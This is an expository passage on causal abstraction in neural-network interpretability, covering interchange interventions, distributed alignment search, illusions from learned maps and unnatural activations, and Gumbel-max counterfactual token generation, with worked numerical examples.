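Activation patching measures how much a component affects an output, but not what the component computes. To test what it computes, a researcher needs a hypothesis specific enough to predict the result of each patch.

The Stanford AI Lab explains the method with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c, without errors. Suppose a researcher proposes that the network first computes S1 = a + b, keeps c separately, and then adds the two. An interchange intervention makes the same swap in this algorithm and in the network, to see whether their outputs still agree:

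1. Run the algorithm on [1, 3, 5]. S1 is 4 and the output is 9.
2. Run it on [4, 5, 6]. S1 is 9 and the output is 15.
3. Return to [1, 3, 5] and set S1 to 9. The output becomes 9 + 5 = 14.
4. Run the network on both inputs, copy the activation that supposedly holds S1 from the second run into the first, and read the output.

If the network also outputs 14, that is evidence for the hypothesis. An activation with different contents would usually have given a different answer:

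| What the copied activation holds | Output after the swap |
| --- | --- |
| a + b | 14 |
| a | 12 |
| b | 11 |
| c | 10 |
| b + c | 12 |
| The complete sum | 15 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 9 |

This pair of inputs does not distinguish an activation that holds *a* from one that holds *b* + *c*, which is one reason to test many pairs.

### The two maps

Causal abstraction is the relation in which a simpler causal model matches a detailed one under corresponding interventions. Two maps define this correspondence. The map τ translates a state of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and the map ω translates an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. For example, if the algorithm's variable S1 is the sum a + b and the network stores that sum doubled, as h = 2(a + b), then τ halves h to get S1, and ω turns do(h = 18) into do(S1 = 9).

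Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the algorithm, L_i is the network after intervention i, and Run gives the resulting values of all the variables. Intervening on the network, running it and translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention and running the algorithm with it. In the example, setting h to 18 in the network on the input [1, 3, 5] must produce 14, because setting S1 to 9 in the algorithm does. The condition applies to every intervention that ω translates and to all the algorithm's variables, including the intermediate ones.

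Some interventions on a network do not translate into interventions on the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard build a small network by hand in which two neurons compute max(0, x1 − x2) and max(0, x2 − x1). The two activations are equal exactly when x1 = x2, so τ can map the pair to "same" or "different". Forcing the pair to (0, 2) or (3, 0) translates into setting the algorithm's variable to "different". Forcing only the first neuron to 0 does not determine whether the two are equal, so ω is undefined for that intervention.

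*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that the condition alone does not specify where in the network a variable is represented. A constructive abstraction specifies this by assigning each of the algorithm's variables its own group of neurons. The groups do not overlap, and some neurons may belong to no group.

That is too strict for most trained networks, which spread a variable over neurons that also encode other variables. The usual solution is to describe a layer in new coordinates and look for the groups there. Most of the disagreement about causal abstraction is over which coordinates to allow.

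### Learning which subspace to swap

The earlier model has two neurons, n1 = harm + chem and n2 = harm − chem. Suppose harm is 1 and chem is 0 in one run, so the neurons are (1, 1). In a second run, harm is 3 and chem is 1, so they are (4, 2). Copying n1 from the second run into the first gives (4, 1), which means harm = 2.5 and chem = 1.5, values from neither run. To swap harm alone, we convert the first run's neurons to harm and chem, change harm from 1 to 3, and convert back, which gives (3, 3).

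Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a conversion. It looks for a rotation R of the layer's activation vector h after which the first k coordinates hold the variable. The swap is

h_new = R⁻¹ [first k coordinates of R h_source, remaining coordinates of R h_base]

The base run is the one that receives the new value, and the source run supplies it. Training leaves the network's weights alone and changes only R:

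1. Draw a base input and a source input.
2. Make the swap in the algorithm and record its output.
3. Make the swap in the network, using the current R.
4. Adjust R by gradient descent so that the network gives the algorithm's output a higher probability.

Standard DAS requires a manual search over k, the size of the subspace, as *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes. A later version, Boundless DAS, learns k too.

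The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of test pairs on which the network and the algorithm give the same output after the swap:

IIA = (number of pairs with matching outputs) / (number of pairs tested)

A network can solve a task perfectly and still have a low IIA, because it may compute the answers differently from the proposed algorithm. The score also depends on which pairs of inputs are tested. If the base and source inputs have the same value of S1, the swap should change nothing, so even an activation with no effect on the output would match the algorithm's prediction. With a yes-or-no output, guessing gets about 50%. The informative pairs are those where the algorithm predicts that the swap will change the output.

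### Approximate matches and random outputs

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm exactly, so researchers measure how much the network's results differ from the algorithm's under matching interventions. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) describes several such measures, which differ mainly in whether they take the worst error over all interventions or the average. Suppose the adding network is off by 50 on one swap in a hundred and correct on the rest. Its worst error is 50, its average error is 0.5 and its IIA is 99%.

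An average also hides where the failures occur. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) links two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions, then searches for groups in which nearly every pair is linked. The algorithm describes the network well within such a group. If the inputs outside these groups were, for example, the sums that require carrying a one, the researcher would know which part of the algorithm to revise.

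An algorithm that matches a network perfectly isn't always preferable to one that doesn't. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that treats one pair of different objects as the same. An algorithm with this exception built in would fit the network better than one that simply compares the two objects. But if we used it, we could no longer say that the network misrepresents that pair, which may be the best explanation of its wrong answer.

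Random outputs need a further extension, since the theory of Geiger and colleagues covers only deterministic models. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, replace each function with a channel, which gives a probability distribution over a variable's values for every setting of its direct causes. The condition becomes

τ_Y ∘ Q_L = Q_H ∘ τ_X

Q_L and Q_H are corresponding queries to the network and the algorithm, such as the distribution of the output Y given the input X under some intervention. The symbol ∘ means "after". Running the network and then translating its output must give the same distribution as translating the input and then running the algorithm.

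Matching distributions is weaker than matching case by case. Suppose a network outputs 1 when a fair coin lands heads, and an algorithm outputs 1 when the same coin lands tails. Both output 1 half the time, but they disagree on every toss. A case-by-case match requires a third map, from the network's noise to the algorithm's noise. Méloux and colleagues define this map but do not test it, because all the high-level models in their experiments are deterministic.

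A deterministic algorithm can still describe a random system if τ discards whatever the randomness changes. The ideal gas law, for example, relates pressure, volume and temperature, which hardly depend on the motion of any one particle because there are so many. For a language model, the natural choice is to let τ take the most probable token, as IIA normally does, since that token is fixed before sampling. Suppose the algorithm predicts "14" and the network gives "14" a probability of 0.9 after the swap. The algorithm has correctly predicted the most probable answer, but about one sample in ten will be something else, and the algorithm doesn't explain when or why. Explaining the sampled answers as well would require an algorithm with its own random step.

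### The non-linear representation dilemma

A rotation can isolate a variable only if the network stores it along straight directions, and some networks don't. For example, small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols can store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's length. To find such variables, a researcher has to allow curved maps.

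Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if every invertible map is allowed, any algorithm is an abstraction of any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
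- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, for each of the algorithm's variables to have its own, with at least one left over in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions that use values arising from actual inputs, which are the ones researchers normally test.

The proof effectively builds a lookup table. Suppose the adding network never computes a + b. Since every input has its own activations, a complicated enough map can still identify the input [1, 3, 5] from a layer's activations, compute a + b = 4, and write 4 in the first new coordinate. The other coordinates keep track of the rest of the input. When a swap changes the 4 to 9, the reverse map can turn the new coordinates into activations that lead to the output 14. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The network passes every such test, but only because the map does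 the addition.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues then checked whether ordinary training can find maps like this. They used invertible neural networks of adjustable size as the flexible maps and compared them with rotations.

The first task was to judge whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are the same within both pairs or different within both pairs. In a trained three-layer network, rotations located the intermediate comparisons well in the early layers and much less well in the third. Flexible maps gave nearly perfect IIA in every layer, which removed the difference between layers that had seemed to show where the network stores the comparisons. The most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80% even on a network with random weights.

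The second task used the indirect-object sentences described earlier. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear, and uses it to choose a name. The researchers tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters:

- With random weights, models of every size reached an IIA of 100%.
- The two smallest models never learn the task, but the algorithm could be aligned with them too, though less accurately after training than before it.
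- The largest model begins to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect IIA throughout training, starting from the random weights.
- With a rotation, IIA rose roughly in step with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end.

The random networks do not solve the task, so the theorem does not apply to them. In practice, the test is easier to pass than the theorem implies.

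Researchers who allow only straight directions may miss variables that the network uses, but allowing curved maps may lead them to find variables that it doesn't use. There is no accepted principle for how much flexibility to allow. Powerful probes have the same problem. Interventions were supposed to avoid it, but using a learned map reintroduces it.

### Limiting the map

The obvious reply is to allow only linear maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that if a variable is easy to read off with a weighted sum, later layers can easily read it too. They also say that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable in a non-linear form. Sutter, Minder and colleagues also lean towards linear maps, since the rotation scores tracked what the models could do, but they admit they can't justify this preference formally.

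Linear maps can fail too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with a neuron g that is −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The rest of the model doesn't use this neuron. Another direction, s, controls the verb, which is singular when s is negative and plural when s is positive.

A linear map can make gender appear to determine whether the verb is plural, even when the model never uses gender. Suppose g encodes the noun's gender, s encodes its number, and the map describes the layer by the coordinates g and r = s − g. For "The man next to the counter", g = −1 and s = −1, so r = 0. Copying g = +1 from "The woman next to the counter" while leaving r at 0 gives s = r + g = +1, and the model continues with "are" instead of "is". s changed only because the map kept s − g constant instead of s.

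Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output, even if the model never connects the two directions. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions. They also found maps that link gender to verb number in a real model, Pythia 1B.

The paper's second case is a hypothesis about addition that, unlike the gender rule, a researcher might seriously propose. Llama 3.1 8B answers more than 99% of two-digit addition problems correctly, and it might do so by storing whether to carry a one. If so, copying that variable's value from "18 + 11", which has no carry, into "27 + 64" should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier work had failed to isolate the carry with a rotation, but a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two coordinates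 gave much better control over the tens digit.

The researchers then removed those two dimensions from the model's activations. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. Many two-digit sums involve a carry, so a model that depended on this subspace should have done much worse. They acknowledge that other components might have compensated for the loss. But the layout of the subspace also suggests a parasite, because the direction that distinguished problems with a carry from those without was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer. When they applied the same method to subject-verb agreement, the two directions could be aligned.

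This weakens the case for linearity as a complete solution. Linearity rules out lookup tables, but it still allows a map that connects two things the network keeps separate. The next section covers related illusions, which arise when a swap pushes the network into states it never reaches by itself.

### New inputs and good explanations

Another reply is that a lookup table should fail on inputs it has not seen. The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on a different set, IIA on the indirect-object task was low.

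The strength of a test on new inputs depends heavily on how much they differ from the training data. The flexible maps that succeeded on random networks also worked on held-out data, but those data came from the same source as the training data. The maps for the carry likewise worked on held-out addition problems. Changing the names, topic or format makes the test harder, but even that might not expose a parasite feature if both of its directions behave the same way on the new inputs. Removing the subspace instead tests whether the network needs it at all.

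Geiger, Harding and Icard build their philosophical account around generalization. In this account, a network implements an algorithm relative to a class of permitted maps. They accept that if the class includes every map, every suitable network implements every suitable algorithm. They do not regard this as absurd, because someone could in principle use each such map to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every true claim of implementation is a good explanation.

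They illustrate the difference with a circuit for the same-or-different task. The intended algorithm compares the first pair, compares the second pair, and then compares the two answers. Their circuit also compares the first pair, but it computes the final answer directly from all four objects, without using the result of that comparison. We can still derive "the second pair is the same" from the two values the circuit stores, so the intended algorithm is an abstraction of the circuit under a permissive enough map. But to set the first comparison to "different", we would have to rewrite the function that computes the final answer, not just change a stored value.

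In their view, we are reluctant to say that this circuit carries out the algorithm because we usually want explanations that hold beyond one fixed list of inputs. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing pairs, we expect the child to solve it with arrows too. An algorithm is useful as an explanation when it supports predictions like this one, and a contrived map gives no reason to expect them to succeed. They cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a model would handle variants of a task, such as a question about a price range asked in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

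This account seems right about explanation, but it makes "the network implements this algorithm" a much weaker statement than most readers would assume. It also relies on contrived maps being hard to find. In the experiments, they were hard to find for one algorithm, whose intermediate variable was a copy of the first object. IIA stayed near 50% with every type of map, probably because the flexible maps were still too small. For the order of names, however, training found perfect maps for random networks. Researchers who claim that a network implements an algorithm should therefore report which maps they allowed, how the same maps performed on an untrained network, and how far the test inputs differed from those used to learn the map.

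### Tests with known answers

Researchers can test these methods most directly on systems whose workings they already know. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses such systems only in part. One of its two tracks compares methods for finding circuits and includes a model trained to contain a known circuit. The other compares methods for locating the variables of a proposed algorithm. On that track, DAS did best, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons.

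However, the second track scores methods by IIA, and the proposed algorithms are hypotheses about real language models, so a high score could come from a map that creates the variable. The carry example was one of the benchmark's own tasks, so a parasite feature could have looked like an improvement. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark, in which two new methods clearly beat DAS. One used orthogonal maps, which are essentially rotations, and the other used non-linear maps. They did about equally well, but the organizers asked for more controls to make sure that such methods find variables in the model instead of learning the variables themselves.

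Low scores are ambiguous as well. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry in two versions of a model solving four-digit problems. On held-out problems, the swap produced the predicted answer only 1.6% and 12.5% of the time. Scores were also low on the tuning problems (3.1% and 9.4%), so overfitting does not explain the failure. The models may not store a carry at that point, or they may store it in a form that a rotation can't isolate.

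Méloux and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by using ten simulated systems with established high-level explanations. These include a gas, a predator-prey population, a gene network, several electronic circuits, a classic microprocessor and a transformer compiled from a known program. For each system, they wrote the map by hand and made deliberately wrong versions of the explanation. They then tested whether each of more than thirty metrics gave low errors to the correct versions and high errors to the wrong ones.

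Metrics based on matching outputs, sensitivity to inputs or shared information did not separate the two reliably. Causal metrics did better, but not all of them were good enough. Six smaller experiments each had a subtle flaw that is invisible in ordinary operation or appears only under particular interventions. IIA detected two of the six.

IIA has two limitations that help explain this. It measures only the output, so an intermediate variable can take the wrong value without affecting the score. It also doesn't test the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out. Suppose the adding network has two extra units that cancel each other in ordinary runs and after every swap of S1. IIA can be perfect even though changing one of those units would change the answer.

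A proposed replacement, the causal abstraction error, averages the mismatch between the two routes over many random interventions, some of which set several variables at once. It can compare intermediate variables as well as outputs. It also randomly disturbs the variables that the explanation treats as irrelevant and checks that nothing changes. It detected all six flaws, but missed two when the random disturbances were left out.

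The disturbances sometimes push a system into unusual states in which even a correct explanation appears to fail. In one of the six experiments, this made the flaw harder to detect.

For most of the systems, about 30 interventions were enough to tell a wrong explanation from a right one, but rare errors take more interventions to find. In the compiled transformer, which ranks the tokens in a sequence, the wrong explanation made a mistake only when the first token was the smallest. With sequences of length n, that happens once in n cases, and detecting it with 95% reliability took about 2.5n interventions. The number of interventions needed depended on how rare the error was, not on the size of the transformer.

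The new metric does not resolve the non-linear representation dilemma. It evaluates a network, an algorithm and a map together, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a complicated enough map could still pass. It also cannot show that the algorithm is the only one that fits, a problem that a later section covers. None of the ten systems is a trained language model. The only transformer among them is compiled, and as with patching methods, success on compiled models may not carry over to trained ones.

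## Interventions that put a network into states it never reaches by itself

An interchange intervention uses only values from real runs, but it can combine them in a way that no input does. Suppose a layer has two neurons whose activations on real inputs always lie on or inside a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. One run gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Copying the first neuron's value from the first run into the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Later layers were not trained on such states, so their response may come from a mechanism that has no effect in normal operation.

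Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that this can happen with any convex region of natural activations except a box whose sides line up with the neurons' axes.

### Choosing the replacement value

The risk depends on what replaces the original activation. Suppose a component's activation is 9 on every harmless prompt and 11 on every harmful one, and the model refuses when that activation is above 10. The table shows four ways to replace the 9 on a harmless prompt, assuming a dataset with equal numbers of harmless and harmful prompts.

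| Replacement | New value | What the experiment tests | How the state can become unnatural |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0 | What if the component contributed nothing? | Zero may be far from every natural value |
| Dataset mean | 10 | What if it contributed its usual amount, with no information about this prompt? | The mean may fall between the natural values |
| Value from another input | 11 | What if it had the activation from that other prompt? | The value is natural but may not fit the rest of the run |
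| Value along a chosen direction | 9 + s | What if the activation moved by s in this direction? | Any large enough s goes out of range |

Zeroing an activation removes both the part that all prompts share and the part that distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. If later layers depend on the shared part, the model may fail on every prompt, which reveals little about refusals. Replacing the activation with its mean, 10, preserves the shared part, but no prompt produces that value. Steering, which moves the activation along a direction, reproduces the natural difference at s = 2 and goes far beyond it at s = 50.

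Steering vectors that work can be much larger than the natural differences between a model's activations. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, gave models prompts with scrambled examples of a task, such as English words paired with the wrong Spanish translations, and added a vector that restores the correct behavior. The effective vectors were 26 times as long as the typical difference between activations on scrambled and correct prompts in a Llama model, and 77 times as long in a Qwen model. The vectors had almost no effect when shrunk to the natural size. Neither did copying in the activation from a correct prompt at the same layer and token, so the large vectors were not recreating the state the model normally reaches there. The researchers picked one task and layer per model where steering worked well, so we don't know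 how common this is.

Steering in a straight line can also push activations out of their natural range because they lie on a curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes a way to steer along the curve instead. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), steering along the curve kept the model's outputs closer to the intended distribution than straight-line steering did.

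### The subspace patching illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a patch can have an effect by combining two directions that have no effect separately.

Suppose a layer has activations (p, q) and the output is Y = 2q. The input changes p, but q is 0 on every real input. If the activations are (0, 0) in the base run and (2, 0) in the source run, Y is 0 in both. Copying p from the source run into the base run gives (2, 0), copying q gives (0, 0), and copying both gives (2, 0), so none of these changes Y.

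Now copy only the part of the activation that lies along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2:

h_new = h_base + [v · (h_source − h_base)] v = (0, 0) + √2 v = (1, 1)

The output becomes 2. The difference in p determines how far the patch moves along v, and any movement along v also changes q. Makelov and colleagues call p "causally disconnected" and q "dormant". Someone who saw only the output would conclude that the network stores information about the input along v and uses it.

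Patching the perpendicular direction, (1, −1)/√2, gives (1, −1) and an output of −2, which cancels the effect of v. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole activation as long as the later computation is close to linear. In that case, a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

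Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small, in the indirect-object task described earlier. They searched an MLP that seems to contribute little to the task for information about which name comes first. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations cannot affect its output. They found a direction with distributed alignment search and then removed the part of it that has no effect on the MLP's output. For comparison, they also found a direction in the residual stream and removed the part that does not affect the name movers' attention queries. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the average preference reversed.

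| What was patched | MLP | Residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. The researchers also found a more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding such a direction is poor evidence that the MLP learned anything about names.

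### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that nothing prevents natural activations from varying along directions that later layers ignore, so mixed directions simply reflect the network's geometry.

Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the disconnected part can make a genuine explanation look false. In their example, a network from the original paper, three neurons have activations (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The third neuron therefore carries the input to the output. Patching it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 raises the output from 1 to 5. When they removed the disconnected part of this neuron's direction, the output rose only to 1.8.

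That figure depends on whether the direction is rescaled. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues did not rescale it afterward. Patching along a line normally uses a direction of length 1, and rescaling to that length brings the output back to 5. But the misleading mixture of the first two neurons also gives 5 after the same removal and rescaling, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The test therefore can't distinguish the genuine direction from the misleading one here, though it has more scope to do so in GPT-2.

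Makelov and colleagues also concede that rotating the axes of the three-neuron network makes the misleading direction look genuine. They still prefer their interpretation of GPT-2, because a similar rotation there would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream, and they regard these as separate parts of the model.

The two groups agree about most of the facts. Both find information about name order mainly in the residual stream after layer 8 and hardly any in the MLP, where patching changed the model's preferred name only about 4% of the time. Both accept that patching a mixed direction changes the output, and they expect such directions to be common. Wu and colleagues consider the 4% a null result, while Makelov and colleagues point out that several components with effects of this size could together change the answer. The random-weight result favors Makelov and colleagues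 on how GPT-2 normally does the task.

### Harmless and harmful divergence

Grant and colleagues measured how often interventions produce unnatural activations. They compared each set of altered activations with the natural activations it was meant to imitate, using the earth mover's distance: the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other. For a baseline, they compared natural activations with each other. Three common methods exceeded the baseline:

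- adding the difference between two groups' average activations
- replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions
- swapping subspaces found by Boundless DAS.

A study's conclusions can still be correct despite such divergence. If later layers depend only on whether an activation is positive, replacing a 3 with a 1 may create a combination of activations that the network never produces by itself, but it cannot change the output. Grant and colleagues call divergence harmless when it has no effect on the computation that a claim is about. The same change could matter for a claim about what happens inside one of those layers.

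Divergence is harmful when it activates a hidden pathway and the researcher takes the result as evidence about normal operation. Grant and colleagues build a small network that assigns an input to class A if any of three units is active. One of these units computes

max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

One unit in the network is inactive on all natural inputs. Class A inputs have activations (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B inputs have (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network now answers A, as intended. But this answer comes entirely from the normally inactive unit, which now has the value 0.5. Grant and colleagues extend the network to show that the same intervention can also produce a third answer, C, in a context where the network would not normally give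 it, which a test covering only other contexts would miss.

To reduce divergence, they add a term to the training objective of distributed alignment search:

total loss = ε × (distance from natural activations) + (error in the predicted output)

The distance is between the altered activation and the average of natural activations that have the intended values of all the algorithm's variables. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, small values of ε reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. On artificial data, a version of the term that covers only the causal dimensions cut the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The directions found with this version also worked better on classes left out of the search.

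The method requires natural examples of every combination of values that a swap might create. The language-model dataset contained few such examples, so the researchers had to generate more. The term also penalizes harmless divergence, and Grant and colleagues warn that a hidden pathway may still be active even when the distance is smaller.

### Checking the step to normal operation

An intervention's effect is real even if it puts the network into an unnatural state. If adding a vector makes a model refuse, a developer can use that vector to control the model. To conclude that the model normally refuses in the same way, we must also assume that the intervention did not activate a dormant pathway. Lin and Liu (2026) call this assumption pathway exclusivity in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*.

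Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found that an altered activation's distance from natural ones is a poor check for whether an intervention succeeded through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. They planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways did nothing on any of the test prompts but could respond to interventions, and switching them off revealed which successful interventions had depended on them. Liu and Chen then scored each check by how well it identified those interventions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", distance to the nearest natural activation scored 0.21 to 0.46. Successes that used a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than successes that didn't.

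Looking at later layers worked better. Liu and Chen reran each intervention while keeping every later MLP neuron within the range it had on natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. This check scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When each neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models.

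This check matters most for learned directions, because training can find whichever pathway is easiest to exploit. In 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task, distributed alignment search relied mainly on planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range. In GPT-2, penalizing unusual activations in later layers reduced this share from nearly all to under 5%, while the search's success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%.

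In models without planted pathways, the check flagged at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions. The main exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B that was not allowed to use the most prominent directions, where about 30% of the successes on subject-verb agreement depended on out-of-range neurons. The low figure for standard interventions is evidence only about pathways that the check can detect. With the same cutoff, the check flagged 80% to 94% of the successes that used out-of-range planted pathways and at most 2.6% of those that used in-range ones. It also leaves attention unrestricted, and Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the excess effects of learned directions inside a network run mostly through attention.

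Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing the effect of a learned direction with the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place. In one small model classifying movie reviews, a direction learned just before the output moved the answer three times as far as patching the whole activation did. When they changed the training objective to match the whole activation's effect instead of maximizing the effect, most of the excess disappeared, in this model and in others. An excess is therefore a warning that the effect may come from the search for a direction rather than from the network, although a direction with no excess could still use a hidden pathway.

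A control position can rule out general disruption as the explanation for an effect. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), interventions at two neighboring tokens moved the activations about equally far from their natural values. Patching one token restored 24.3% of the model's stated confidence, while patching the other restored none. This is good evidence that disruption alone did not cause the effect, but it does not rule out a hidden pathway specific to one token.

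The most demanding test checks whether later computation uses the new value correctly. Shih and colleagues trained a model to track a state through a series of moves, then edited its internal record of that state without changing the text. The model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match. A vector that only pushed the model toward one answer would not have this effect. But the test requires knowing exactly what should follow from each value, which is easy in an invented task and rarely possible for a concept such as harmfulness.

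## Asking what one sampled output would have been

Rerunning a network shows what its scores would have been after an intervention, but not what text the sampler would have drawn. Suppose a model complied with a harmful request, and an investigator wants to know whether it would have refused if one activation had been different. The investigator can compute how changing the activation affects the probability of a refusal, but whether the model would have refused in this run also depends on the random draw.

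Consider a model that chooses between only two tokens, A and B. It gave A a probability of 0.6, and the sampler drew A. An intervention on the network would have lowered that probability to 0.4. How likely is it that the sampler would still have drawn A? Here are three possible samplers:

- **Fresh draw.** The sampler makes an unrelated draw whenever the probabilities change. The chance of A is 0.4.
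- **Fixed order.** The sampler picks a random number u between 0 and 1 and chooses A if u is below A's probability. Since it drew A, u was below 0.6. It would still draw A if u was also below 0.4, which has a chance of 2/3.
- **Sorted order.** The sampler uses u in the same way but always lists the more probable token first. Before the intervention that was A, so u was below 0.6. After the intervention it is B, which now has a probability of 0.6, so the same u gives B. The chance of A is 0.

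All three samplers draw A 60% of the time without the intervention and 40% of the time with it. Even unlimited samples from both conditions would therefore not distinguish the samplers, and neither would samples from any other intervention on the network. The perfect drug trial described earlier had the same problem.

The probabilities still limit the answer. Let p be A's probability before the intervention and p′ its probability after it. The share of draws that give A both times is at most the smaller of p and p′, and at least p + p′ − 1. Dividing by p gives

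max(0, (p + p′ − 1)/p) ≤ chance that A would still have been drawn ≤ min(1, p′/p)

In the example, the chance can be anything from 0 to 2/3. The range is much narrower when the probabilities are extreme. If the intervention lowers the probability of A from 0.99 to 0.01, the chance is at most about 1%, so even an investigator who knows nothing about the sampler can be nearly certain that the output would have changed.

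### Adding noise to every score

To get a single answer, researchers have to specify how the sampler works. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, and Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, independently chose the same mechanism, called Gumbel-max. It adds random noise to the score of every token and picks the token with the highest total:

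T = argmax_v (ℓ_v + G_v)

Here ℓ_v is the logit of token v, and each G_v is drawn independently from the Gumbel distribution, for which P(G ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x)). A program can draw G_v by computing −log(−log V) from a uniform random number V. The probability that a token has the highest ℓ_v + G_v is exactly the probability that the network assigned to it.

In the example, we can use the log probabilities as logits, which are −0.51 for A and −0.92 for B. A wins if G_A − G_B is greater than −0.41, which happens 60% of the time. The intervention swaps the logits, so A then wins only if the difference is greater than 0.41, which happens 40% of the time. Any difference greater than 0.41 is also greater than −0.41, so with the same noise, A has a 0.4/0.6 = 2/3 chance of being drawn again, the highest value that the bounds allow.

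To apply this to a particular run, the program has to reuse that run's noise. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens needs 100,000 noise values for each token of text, so Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator instead of the values themselves. The state takes only a few integers. Suppose they want to know how an answer would have continued if its tenth token had been "purple" instead of "blue". They keep the first nine tokens, replace the tenth, and compute each later token from the network's new scores and the original noise for that position. Restarting the generator from the same seed after the replacement would not work, because the eleventh token would get the first token's noise.

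The method is sensitive to length because the noise is assigned by token position. If the new text expresses the same idea with one more token, all the later noise is applied one token too early in the sentence.

Usually nobody has stored the noise. Ravfogel and colleagues show how to infer it from the text, given the network's logits at each position:

1. Draw the winning total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by log Σ_v exp(ℓ_v). *TACC* (2026), which uses the same noise in another kind of causal model, notes that the size of the winning total is independent of which option wins. The observed token therefore doesn't affect this step.
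2. For every other token, draw a total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's logit, allowing only values below the winning total.
3. Subtract each token's logit from its total. The remainder is its noise.

Suppose this gives totals of 0.70 for A and 0.10 for B. The noise is then 1.21 for A and 1.02 for B. After the intervention the totals are 0.29 and 0.51, so the output would be B. If B's original total had been −0.60, its noise would be 0.32, and the output would still be A after the intervention. Both sets of noise are consistent with the observed token, A. Repeating the inference many times gives A in two thirds of cases, whereas stored noise gives a single definite answer.

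### Counterfactual stability

Gumbel-max appeals to researchers because it has counterfactual stability. If the sampler drew token A, then under the same noise another token can replace A only if the intervention multiplies that token's probability by a larger factor than A's. Chatzi and colleagues give the example of an intervention that raises the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.7 and lowers that of B from 0.4 to 0.3. With the same noise, Gumbel-max would always draw A again, but a draw with new noise would give B 30% of the time.

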